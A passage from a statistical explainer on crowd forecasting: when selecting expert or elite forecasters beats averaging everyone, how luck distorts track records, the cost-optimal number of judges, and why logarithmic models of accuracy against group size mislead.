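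Choosing too few forecasters can cancel the advantage. Mannes and colleagues had 80 students choose among 11 economists' forecasts of a short-term interest rate over 24 half-years. Always averaging all 11 forecasts would have given an average error of 0.48 percentage points. Averaging only the two economists who were most accurate in the previous half-year would have given an error of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for the top three and 0.46 for the top six. Half of the students were free to average any number of economists, and they most often chose two (29 per cent of choices) or all 11 (28 per cent). Only 16 of the 80 students did better than always averaging all 11.

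### Good records and good luck

In the second half of 2005, the economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate forecaster on the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of about 50. Mannes and colleagues report that he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation in the next six months.

In a large crowd, some forecasters will have impressive records by chance alone. If fifty people who know nothing guess the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one gets eight or more right. Short records can also hide real knowledge. Budescu and Chen's *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds* gives the example of a stock market that rises on 60 per cent of days. Over ten independent days, a forecaster who correctly expects the market to rise, and predicts a rise every day, has a 37 per cent chance of being right on five days or fewer.

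In the cattle example, where the weaker judges guess 5 lb too high, choosing the true best five cuts the expected squared error from 48.3 to 38. If the records are pure luck, the chosen five are a random draw and the expected squared error rises to 61.8. That increase is larger than the reduction from choosing correctly. If those were the only two possibilities, selection would reduce the expected error only if the chance of picking the true best five were above about 57 per cent.

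Records from a long forecasting tournament suggest that both skill and luck matter. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared forecasters' rankings in successive seasons, each with more than 100 questions. The correlation between one season's rank and the next was 0.38 for people who gave probabilities directly and 0.20 for traders in prediction markets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order never changed. One large bet can determine a trader's rank for the season. These figures leave out the top 2 per cent, who moved to a separate group, so they probably understate how well the rankings persist.

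Budescu and Chen propose a different way to rank people. They calculate the crowd's score on past questions with and without each judge and keep the judges who improved it. A moderately accurate judge who is often right when the others are wrong can therefore rank above a very accurate judge who repeats the majority. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, they applied this method to 1,233 people's forecasts of almost 200 events. Weighting people by their contribution beat both equal weights and weights based on individual accuracy. They found the same with economic forecasts from the European Central Bank.

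### Picking captains in a football game

Goldstein and colleagues had a much larger crowd to choose from, the managers in a fantasy football game. Managers earn points according to how real footballers perform, and each week they name one footballer as captain, whose points count double. The researchers treated each choice of captain as a vote, so the crowd's choice in each of the season's 38 weeks was the most popular captain.

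A manager's experience and past ranking explained 23 per cent of the variation in scores, so the game involves some skill. The researchers fitted a similar model to earlier seasons and used it to rank 61,635 managers before the 2012/13 season. A random manager's captains earned 212 points over the season, while the whole crowd's choices earned about 280. Every crowd of top-ranked managers, from the best one to the best 10,000, earned more than 300. Of those 10,000 managers, 93 per cent earned less than that with their own captains.

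Goldstein and colleagues modelled voters who choose independently between two options but differ in skill, to explain why a large crowd can be less accurate than a smaller one. The best voter is right 80 per cent of the time, and each later voter's edge over chance is 2 per cent smaller than the one before. Everyone is right more than half the time, yet the majority is most accurate with only the best 61 voters. By the normal approximation, the majority of those 61 is right more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent for the best 1,000 and about 62 per cent for the best 10,000. Under Condorcet's theorem, accuracy is guaranteed to improve steadily with group size only when voters are equally good. In this model, it falls because the votes of thousands of people who are barely better than chance outweigh those of the skilled.

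A rule of thumb follows from the same model. The majority's accuracy depends on the sum of its members' edges divided by the square root of their number, k. Adding a voter with edge e to a group whose average edge is m raises that ratio if

(km + e)/√(k + 1) > km/√k

which, except in very small groups, is true when e is more than about half of m. In a group whose members are right 70 per cent of the time on average, the edge is 20 points, so someone who is right 60 per cent of the time is worth adding. Goldstein and colleagues call this adding anyone who is "not half bad". It assumes that votes are independent, and an organiser would have to estimate each person's edge from a record that contains luck.

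### Elite crowds in polls and markets

The forecasting tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied ran from 2011 to 2015, with funding from a US intelligence research agency. After each season, the top 2 per cent of forecasters joined an elite group, the superforecasters. In the fourth season, the elite and the other forecasters answered the same 136 questions, either by trading in a prediction market with play money or by giving probabilities in teams. The table shows the crowds' average Brier scores on the original scale of 0 to 2, where lower is better.

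| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team forecasts, combined | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

The elite crowds were less than a third the size of the others, but their scores were about a fifth better with both markets and team forecasts. The difference between the two methods was too small to distinguish from chance.

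Adding more elite forecasters helped only a little. The simple average of all ten elite teams scored 0.166 (lower is better), and the average of two teams drawn at random, 24 to 28 people in total, scored 0.176. If the score approaches its limit in inverse proportion to the number of teams, an unlimited number of such teams would score about 0.164. The simple average of more than 400 ordinary forecasters scored 0.228.

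The comparison mixes skill with other differences between the groups. Elite forecasters had attended workshops, knew they had been successful and, in the team forecasts, worked with other elite members, whereas 62 per cent of the ordinary forecasters had joined the project that season. Experience and elite teammates may explain some of the elite forecasters' advantage, although an organiser who keeps good forecasters together would benefit from these as well.

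On Metaculus, selection has done less well. For each question, one analysis selected the 5 to 30 forecasters who had the best reputation scores before the question opened, and combined their forecasts in the site's usual way. These groups never clearly beat the whole community, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. The best five did worse than everyone else combined. Outdated forecasts may be part of the problem, since the analysis scored each question over its whole life and a few good forecasters may not update theirs.

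The site's own algorithm gives better forecasters more weight without ignoring the rest, and pushes the combined forecast away from 50 per cent. It beat the community prediction in most comparisons, although the analysis cannot show how much of the advantage came from the weights. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* (Huang, Broomell and Golman) describes weighting as suitable when judges have established records and stable accuracy. A plain average of the best few needs less information, because the organiser only has to rank people roughly.

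### How many judges are worth paying for

Each extra judge takes money or time, so the most accurate crowd may not be the best one to hire. Duke University's Fuqua School of Business describes a class exercise in which Soll asks students to guess the value of the nickels that fit in a water bottle. A randomly chosen student's guess is off by $45 on average, the average of two guesses by $35, and the average of three by $30. If each dollar of error cost a firm $1 and each judge charged $7, the second judge would be worth hiring because they would save the firm $10, but the third would save only $5.

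The error formula gives a general answer for averages. Let L be the cost of each unit of squared error and c the cost of each judge. The expected total cost is

L[b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N] + cN

The floor, b² + ρσ², costs the same at every size. As N increases, the removable error falls and the judges' fees rise. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

−L(1 − ρ)σ²/N² + c = 0, so N* = √(L(1 − ρ)σ²/c)

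In the earlier worked example, (1 − ρ)σ² was 70. If each unit of squared error costs £1 and each judge costs 70p, the best number of judges is N* = √(70/0.7) = 10.

| Crowd size (N) | Cost of removable error | Cost of judges | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £70.00 | £0.70 | £70.70 |
| 5 | £14.00 | £3.50 | £17.50 |
| 10 | £7.00 | £7.00 | £14.00 |
| 20 | £3.50 | £14.00 | £17.50 |
| 40 | £1.75 | £28.00 | £29.75 |

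The tenth judge reduces the cost of error by 78p and the eleventh by 64p, so hiring stops at ten when each judge's fee is between those amounts. At the best group size, total fees always equal the cost of the remaining error. Hiring half or twice as many judges raises the sum of these two costs by 25 per cent, so a rough estimate of the best size is usually good enough.

The best crowd size grows with the square root of the cost of errors, so if errors become four times as costly, the crowd should double, from 10 to 20. A logarithmic model gives a different rule. A higher error correlation lowers N* because it leaves less error for averaging to remove. If (1 − ρ)σ² is 10 instead of 70, the best size falls from 10 to 4.

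The formula can also be used to work out how costly errors must be to justify the size of an existing crowd. For economists' growth forecasts one quarter ahead, Diebold and colleagues' estimates put the part of the squared error that averaging can remove at about 3.7 squared percentage points. A survey of 40 economists then minimises total cost only if each squared percentage point of error costs more than 400 times as much as each respondent. For a survey of ten, the ratio is about 27. Surveys also serve other purposes, such as showing how much economists disagree.

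The same calculation can compare cheap judges with skilled ones. At the best crowd size, the total cost is L × floor + 2√(L(1 − ρ)σ²c). For the judges above, at L = 1, that is 39 + 14 = £53. Suppose experts have a floor of 30 and a removable error of 40 but charge £5 each. Their best crowd is three, for a total of about £58, so the cheap judges cost less overall. If each unit of squared error costs £10 instead of £1, the best crowd of cheap judges is 32, for a total of £434, while the best crowd of experts is nine, for a total of £389. Experts are the better choice when each unit costs more than about £2.50, because their lower floor then saves more than their fees add.

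That comparison leaves out the cost of finding the experts. Mannes and colleagues point out that collecting past forecasts is costly, particularly when many are needed to identify the good forecasters. At the higher stakes, the experts save about £45 per forecast, so a search that cost £4,500 would pay for itself after 100 forecasts if the people it found were skilled and not just lucky.

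## What a logarithmic model of group size assumes

The square-root rule for the best number of judges depends on the inverse-size model, in which the removable error shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Many analysts instead use a logarithmic model, which assumes that every doubling of the crowd improves accuracy by the same amount. This model predicts more than just diminishing returns, and most of its predictions are wrong for averages.

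### Three curves that flatten

Researchers use three simple formulas for error as a function of crowd size N:

- logarithmic model: error = A − g log₂N
- power-law model: error = A/Nᵏ
- inverse-size model: error = a/N + b

In the logarithmic and power-law models, A is the error of a single judge. Each doubling of the crowd subtracts g from the error in the logarithmic model, cuts it by a fixed percentage in the power-law model, and halves its distance from the floor, b, in the inverse-size model. In all three, the eleventh judge reduces the error less than the second does. But as the crowd grows, the logarithmic model eventually predicts an error below zero, while the error approaches zero in the power-law model and b in the inverse-size model.

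In the earlier worked example, the expected squared error for N judges was 39 + 70/N, or 109 for one judge and 43.4 for sixteen. An analyst who knew only those two values could fit either a logarithm that falls by 16.4 with each doubling of the group or a power law that falls by 20.6 per cent.

| Crowd size (N) | True squared error | Logarithm | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
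| 2 | 74 | 92.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 68.8 |
| 8 | 47.8 | 59.8 | 54.6 |
| 16 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 32 | 41.2 | 27.0 | 34.5 |
| 64 | 40.1 | 10.6 | 27.4 |
| 128 | 39.5 | −5.8 | 21.7 |

Both curves overestimate the squared error for crowds of 2 to 8 judges and underestimate it for crowds above 16. At 128 judges the logarithm predicts a negative squared error, which is impossible. The power law predicts 21.7, which is possible for a squared error but far below the floor of 39.

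The gain per doubling also depends on which group sizes the analyst measured. For the same judges, a logarithmic curve through N = 1 and N = 4 falls by 26.3 with each doubling, and one through N = 1 and N = 64 falls by 11.5.

Over a narrow range, a logarithm approximates the true error closely. If it matches the true errors at N and 4N judges, it is off at 2N by only an eighth of the removable error at N. In the example, a logarithm that matches at 4 and 16 judges is off at 8 by 2.2 points out of 47.8. Few experiments are precise enough to detect a gap of that size, which is one reason published work still uses logarithms.

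### How many judges a logarithm recommends

The choice of curve matters more when someone uses it to decide how many people to hire. With a cost of L for each unit of squared error and a fee of c for each judge, the logarithmic model gives a total cost of

L(A − g log₂N) + cN

The slope of this total is zero when

N* = Lg/(c ln 2)

With L = £1, c = 70p and g = 16.4, the logarithmic model gives a recommended crowd of about 34 judges. The inverse-size model, which is correct for this example, gives 10. Thirty-four judges cost £23.80 in fees and leave £2.06 of removable error, a total of £25.86, compared with £14 for ten judges. The power law gives about 19 judges, for a total of £16.98.

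The logarithmic model makes the best crowd size proportional to the cost of errors, when it should be proportional to the square root of that cost. If errors become four times as costly, the recommended crowd rises from 34 judges to 135, but the best number is then 20. The model also implies that an organiser should spend the same total on judges whatever they charge. That total is £23.67 in the example, so halving the fee to 35p would double the recommended crowd to 68, but the best number would be 14.

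The recommended number of judges also depends on the range of crowd sizes measured. An analyst who fitted the logarithm to crowds of one and four would hire 54 judges, and one who fitted it to crowds of one and 64 would hire 24.

### Why averages rule the logarithm out

Diebold and colleagues proved that when a crowd is drawn at random from a fixed pool and its average is scored by squared error, the error curve must follow a/N + b. A logarithm can therefore only approximate it. Their curves for economists fitted the formula almost perfectly, even though formal tests rejected its assumption that every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation.

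The Brier score is a squared error, so the result applies to crowds that average probabilities as well as crowds that average guesses. It does not apply to medians, majority votes or absolute errors, so the effect of group size on those has to be measured.

Older results on economists' forecasts fit the inverse-size curve. *The Value of Crowdsourcing*, a working paper about company earnings forecasts, cites a 1995 study by Batchelor and Dua in which combining two economists' forecasts improved accuracy by 9 per cent and combining ten improved it by 16.4 per cent. Under the inverse-size curve, two forecasters remove half of the removable error and ten remove 90 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent with two implies 16.2 per cent with ten. With the same gain for two forecasters, a logarithmic curve would give 30 per cent for ten, and a power law would give 27 per cent.

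### Picking the best answer

A logarithm describes some other ways of using a crowd much better. Sometimes the organiser picks the best answer instead of combining them, as a firm does when it asks several engineers for a design and tests each one. This works only if somebody can recognise a good answer.

Suppose the quality of the designs follows a normal distribution. The table gives the expected quality of the best of N designs, in standard deviations above the average design.

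| Designs (N) | Expected quality of the best | Gain per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.22 |

The gain per doubling falls slowly. Each doubling between 100 and 1,000 designs adds 59 per cent as much as the doubling from 5 to 10 designs. For the average of N guesses, the figure is under 3 per cent.

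How much the best of N answers improves as N grows depends on the upper tail of the quality distribution. The best answer is typically about as good as the level that one answer in N exceeds. Doubling N halves that fraction, so the gain from a doubling is the extra quality needed to make an answer twice as rare. If quality has an exponential tail, this gain is the same at every level, and the expected best approaches a logarithm of N, with each doubling adding 0.69 times the average quality. A normal tail thins out faster, so the gains shrink. If quality has a ceiling, as it does when an answer can only be right or wrong, the curve must eventually flatten.

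Imperfect selection reduces the gain without changing the shape of the curve. If designs are picked by a test whose scores have correlation r with true quality, and both follow a normal distribution, the expected quality of the chosen design is r times the figure in the table. With r = 0.5, the top-scoring of 1,000 designs is on average 1.62 standard deviations better than the mean design, about as good as the true best of twelve.

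Vercammen and colleagues note that people who post tasks on crowdsourcing sites rarely know in advance which workers are best, so picking the best worker is usually impractical. Picking the best estimate of an unknown number is even harder, because anyone who could recognise the closest guess would already know the answer. The best-of-N argument therefore supports a logarithmic model for inventions, designs and puzzles with checkable solutions, but not for the guesses and forecasts that most research on crowds studies.

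### Votes on questions of very different difficulty

Majority-vote accuracy can also grow roughly logarithmically with group size if the questions vary widely in difficulty. The argument below is derived from the jury formula and checked numerically, and is not a result from the published studies.

*Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on groups of small language models, gives a convenient approximation for the accuracy of a majority of N independent voters who are each right with probability p:

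P(N) ≈ Φ(√N (2p − 1) / (2√(p(1 − p))))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z, and e = p − ½ is the voters' edge over chance. On close questions, the formula is roughly Φ(2e√N), so accuracy depends only on e√N, and a question with half the edge needs four times as many voters for the same accuracy. A majority is right about 98 per cent of the time when N reaches 1/e². That takes 100 voters if the edge is 10 percentage points, 400 if it is 5, and 1,600 if it is 2.5.

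Accuracy on each question therefore stops improving at a crowd size that depends on the question's edge. If a set contains equal numbers of questions with edges of 2.5 to 5, 5 to 10, and 10 to 20 points, each fourfold increase in crowd size settles about the same number of questions, so accuracy over the whole set rises by about the same amount each time.

The algebra is short. Because accuracy depends only on e√N, a small increase in ln N has the same effect as raising every question's ln e by half as much. If the values of ln e are spread evenly between a smallest edge e₁ and a largest edge e₂, the rate at which average accuracy rises with ln N is

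½ [Φ(2e₂√N) − Φ(2e₁√N)] / ln(e₂/e₁)

When the crowd is large enough to settle the easiest questions but too small to make much difference on the closest ones, the first Φ is near 1 and the second is near ½. Accuracy then rises by about 1/(4 ln(e₂/e₁)) for each unit increase in ln N, so it is approximately a logarithmic function of crowd size.

The next table tests this on a mixed set of six equally common kinds of question, on which 82, 66, 58, 54, 52 and 51 per cent of voters are right, so each edge over 50 per cent is half the one before. It also includes a set in which 60 per cent of voters are right on every question, and a version of the mixed set in which only 48 and 49 per cent are right on the two closest kinds. A coin toss settles ties. The figures for up to 16 voters are exact, and those for larger groups use the normal approximation.

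| Voters (N) | All questions at 60% | Six kinds of question | Six kinds, two misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 64.5% | 63.0% |
| 16 | 78.7% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 64 | 94.7% | 80.4% | 74.1% |
| 256 | 99.9% | 87.7% | 75.5% |
| 1,024 | 100.0% | 93.9% | 72.6% |

With six kinds of question, the four steps from 4 voters to 1,024, each of which quadruples the group, add 8.1, 7.8, 7.3 and 6.2 points, which is close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The line bends at the end because the set contains no questions closer to even than 51 per cent, which leaves a crowd of a thousand little room to improve. When all questions are equally hard, the same steps add 13.9, 16.0, 5.2 and 0.1 points.

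Real sets of questions may not meet these conditions. In the example, a large share of the questions, a third, are almost evenly split. The votes must also be independent given each question's difficulty. *Cognitive Cells* handles correlated votes by replacing N with the equivalent number of independent voters. With a correlation of only 0.01, that number never exceeds 100, and accuracy in the mixed set would level off at about 83 per cent. The paper also limits the formula to questions where all the wrong voters must choose the same wrong answer. When wrong votes scatter over many options, the right answer can win with a minority of the votes.

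Misleading questions matter most when voters are almost evenly split on them. In the last column, accuracy rises almost logarithmically up to 64 voters, peaks at around 256 and then falls towards 67 per cent. If voters were less evenly split on the misleading questions, accuracy would peak much earlier, as it did at seven voters in the committee example. If instead a quarter of the questions at every level of difficulty were misleading, the curve would stay logarithmic over the same range but with half the slope, because each doubling of the group would settle some questions the wrong way.

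### What two commonly cited papers show

Researchers who model accuracy with the logarithm of group size sometimes cite Navajas et al. (2018), the Buenos Aires experiment, and Peeters, Rao and Wolk (2021), the forecasting contest. Both papers support diminishing returns, but neither fits a logarithmic model in its main text.

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* reports a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether average error differs between crowd sizes by more than chance would explain. The test compares five sizes and gives F = 477.3 in both the preprint and the published article. It ignores the order of the sizes, so swapping all the errors for one size with those for another would not change F. The graph shows that error falls as the crowd grows, but the test can't distinguish between a logarithm, a power law and an inverse-size curve.

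Navajas and colleagues' main claim is that the average of four consensus estimates beats a crowd of individuals "of any size", which fits badly with a logarithmic model. In such a model, the crowd's error falls by a fixed amount each time its size doubles, so a large enough crowd would beat the four groups. The claim makes sense only if the crowd's error levels off.

Peeters, Rao and Wolk compared groups of two, three and four as separate categories. That range covers only one doubling, which is not enough to tell whether the next doubling would bring the same gain, a smaller one or none. Their theory does not predict a logarithm either, since its equilibrium is the same for every group size.

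The citation "Peeters et al. (2021)" can also lead to the wrong paper. *Hybrid collective intelligence in a human–AI society* (Peeters, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020), which some references date to 2021, has a different first author and is about people and AI systems working together. A reader who sees the short citation supporting a claim about group size should check which paper it refers to.

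### Analyses that do use a logarithm

Charles Dillon fit a logarithm in his study of Metaculus questions for Rethink Priorities, for two reasons. The number of forecasters per question was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, apart from a few very popular questions, and he was already confident that a fixed number of extra forecasters matters more when there are few to begin with. Both are sensible reasons not to use a straight line, but the second applies equally to a power law or an inverse-size curve.

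Within the range of his data, the choice causes no obvious problem. His line starts at a Brier score of 0.233 for one forecaster and falls by 0.012 per doubling, so it would not reach zero until a question had about 700,000 forecasters. His data also provide little evidence about the curve's shape. When he followed 163 questions as their crowds grew from 2 forecasters to 32, the four successive doublings improved the score by 0.003, 0.036, 0.004 and 0.015. These gains are neither constant, as a logarithm predicts, nor halving, as an inverse-size curve predicts. A logarithm fitted to the five points has a root-mean-square error of 0.007, compared with 0.010 for an inverse-size curve. This slightly favours the logarithm, but all five points come from the same questions.

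The analysis of random Metaculus crowds described earlier calls the improvement "approximately logarithmic", meaning that each doubling of the crowd, whether from 10 forecasters to 20 or from 100 to 200, improves the score by roughly the same percentage. A constant percentage gain per doubling describes a power law. In a logarithmic model, each doubling improves the score by the same number of points, so the percentage gain grows as the score improves.

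At the group sizes that forecasting sites reach, a constant percentage gain per doubling is almost impossible to tell apart from a constant gain in points. Suppose ten forecasters score 0.200, where lower is better, and each doubling lowers the score by either 5 per cent or 0.010 points. At 160 forecasters the scores are 0.163 and 0.160. They differ clearly only after many more doublings, reaching 0.120 and 0.100 at about 10,000 forecasters.

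The percentages are also sensitive to how they are calculated. Suppose a larger crowd improves the score on one question from 0.05 to 0.01 and on another from 0.30 to 0.20. The average score falls by 40 per cent, but the average of the two percentage gains is 57 per cent. To limit this problem, the analysis left out scores below 0.01, and its author warned that a different cutoff would have changed the curve.

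If Metaculus simply averaged its forecasts, the theorem would imply that going from 100 to 200 forecasters gains a tenth as many points as going from 10 to 20. The site uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Still, a gain that persists in large crowds needs some explanation other than the cancelling of individual errors. One possible explanation is the timing of forecasts, which the analyst suspected of exaggerating the benefit of size.

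*The Value of Crowdsourcing* instead uses the plain number of forecasters. It studies 57,855 forecasts of 7,528 quarterly results on Estimize, a website where anyone can predict companies' earnings. Estimize's average forecast missed by 0.186 per cent of the share price. In the regression, 7.22 more forecasters (one standard deviation) reduced that error by 12 per cent. The paper uses the natural logarithm of the number of forecasters only as a check, and the results were similar, according to two footnotes.

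Taken literally, the straight line is even less plausible than a logarithm. Each added contributor would remove the same amount of error, so a company with about 61 more contributors than average would have no error at all. Both versions passed because companies averaged fewer than six contributors, and a straight line and a logarithm look much alike over such a short range. Companies that attract many forecasters may also be easier to predict, which would affect both versions equally.

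None of these three analyses compares the logarithm with a curve that has a floor.

### Checking a curve before using it

The simplest check is to calculate the gain per doubling between successive group sizes, which is the change in error divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two sizes. This gain stays the same at every step if the curve is logarithmic, and halves with each doubling if error follows an inverse-size curve.

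In Keck and Tang's weight-guessing experiment, the gains per doubling for people without special instructions were 2.36 lb from one judge to two, 1.10 from two to five, 0.51 from five to ten, 0.27 from ten to twenty and 0.22 from twenty to thirty. These gains are close to the inverse-size pattern, whereas a logarithmic model predicts the same gain from every doubling. Keck and Tang measured absolute error, so no theorem guaranteed this pattern.

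A stricter check is to fit each formula to the smaller crowds and test its predictions for the larger ones. The table shows the results for the same experiment, with each formula fitted by least squares to the errors for 1, 2, 5 and 10 judges (or to the logarithms of those errors, for the power law).

| Crowd size (N) | Measured error (lb) | Inverse-size | Power law | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
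| 20 | 28.97 | 29.02 | 27.72 | 27.55 |
| 30 | 28.84 | 28.94 | 27.06 | 26.80 |

The inverse-size curve is off by at most 0.1 lb. The other two predict improvements of more than a pound that did not happen. The larger crowds in this test come from the same people and photographs as the smaller ones, so the test checks the shape of the curve but not how well it would apply to new people or photographs.

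All three formulas fall steadily, so none can describe a curve that peaks at a particular crowd size, such as the chance of a near hit that Nobre and Fontanari measured for the candy jar and the book. Plotting the raw points before fitting a formula will usually reveal such a peak, provided the measured sizes extend beyond it.

A fitted curve should be used only within the range of group sizes it was fitted to. Reports of a gain per doubling should state that range, as in "0.012 per doubling between 2 and 181 forecasters" for Dillon's line. Otherwise, readers can't tell that the data don't cover a crowd of ten thousand.
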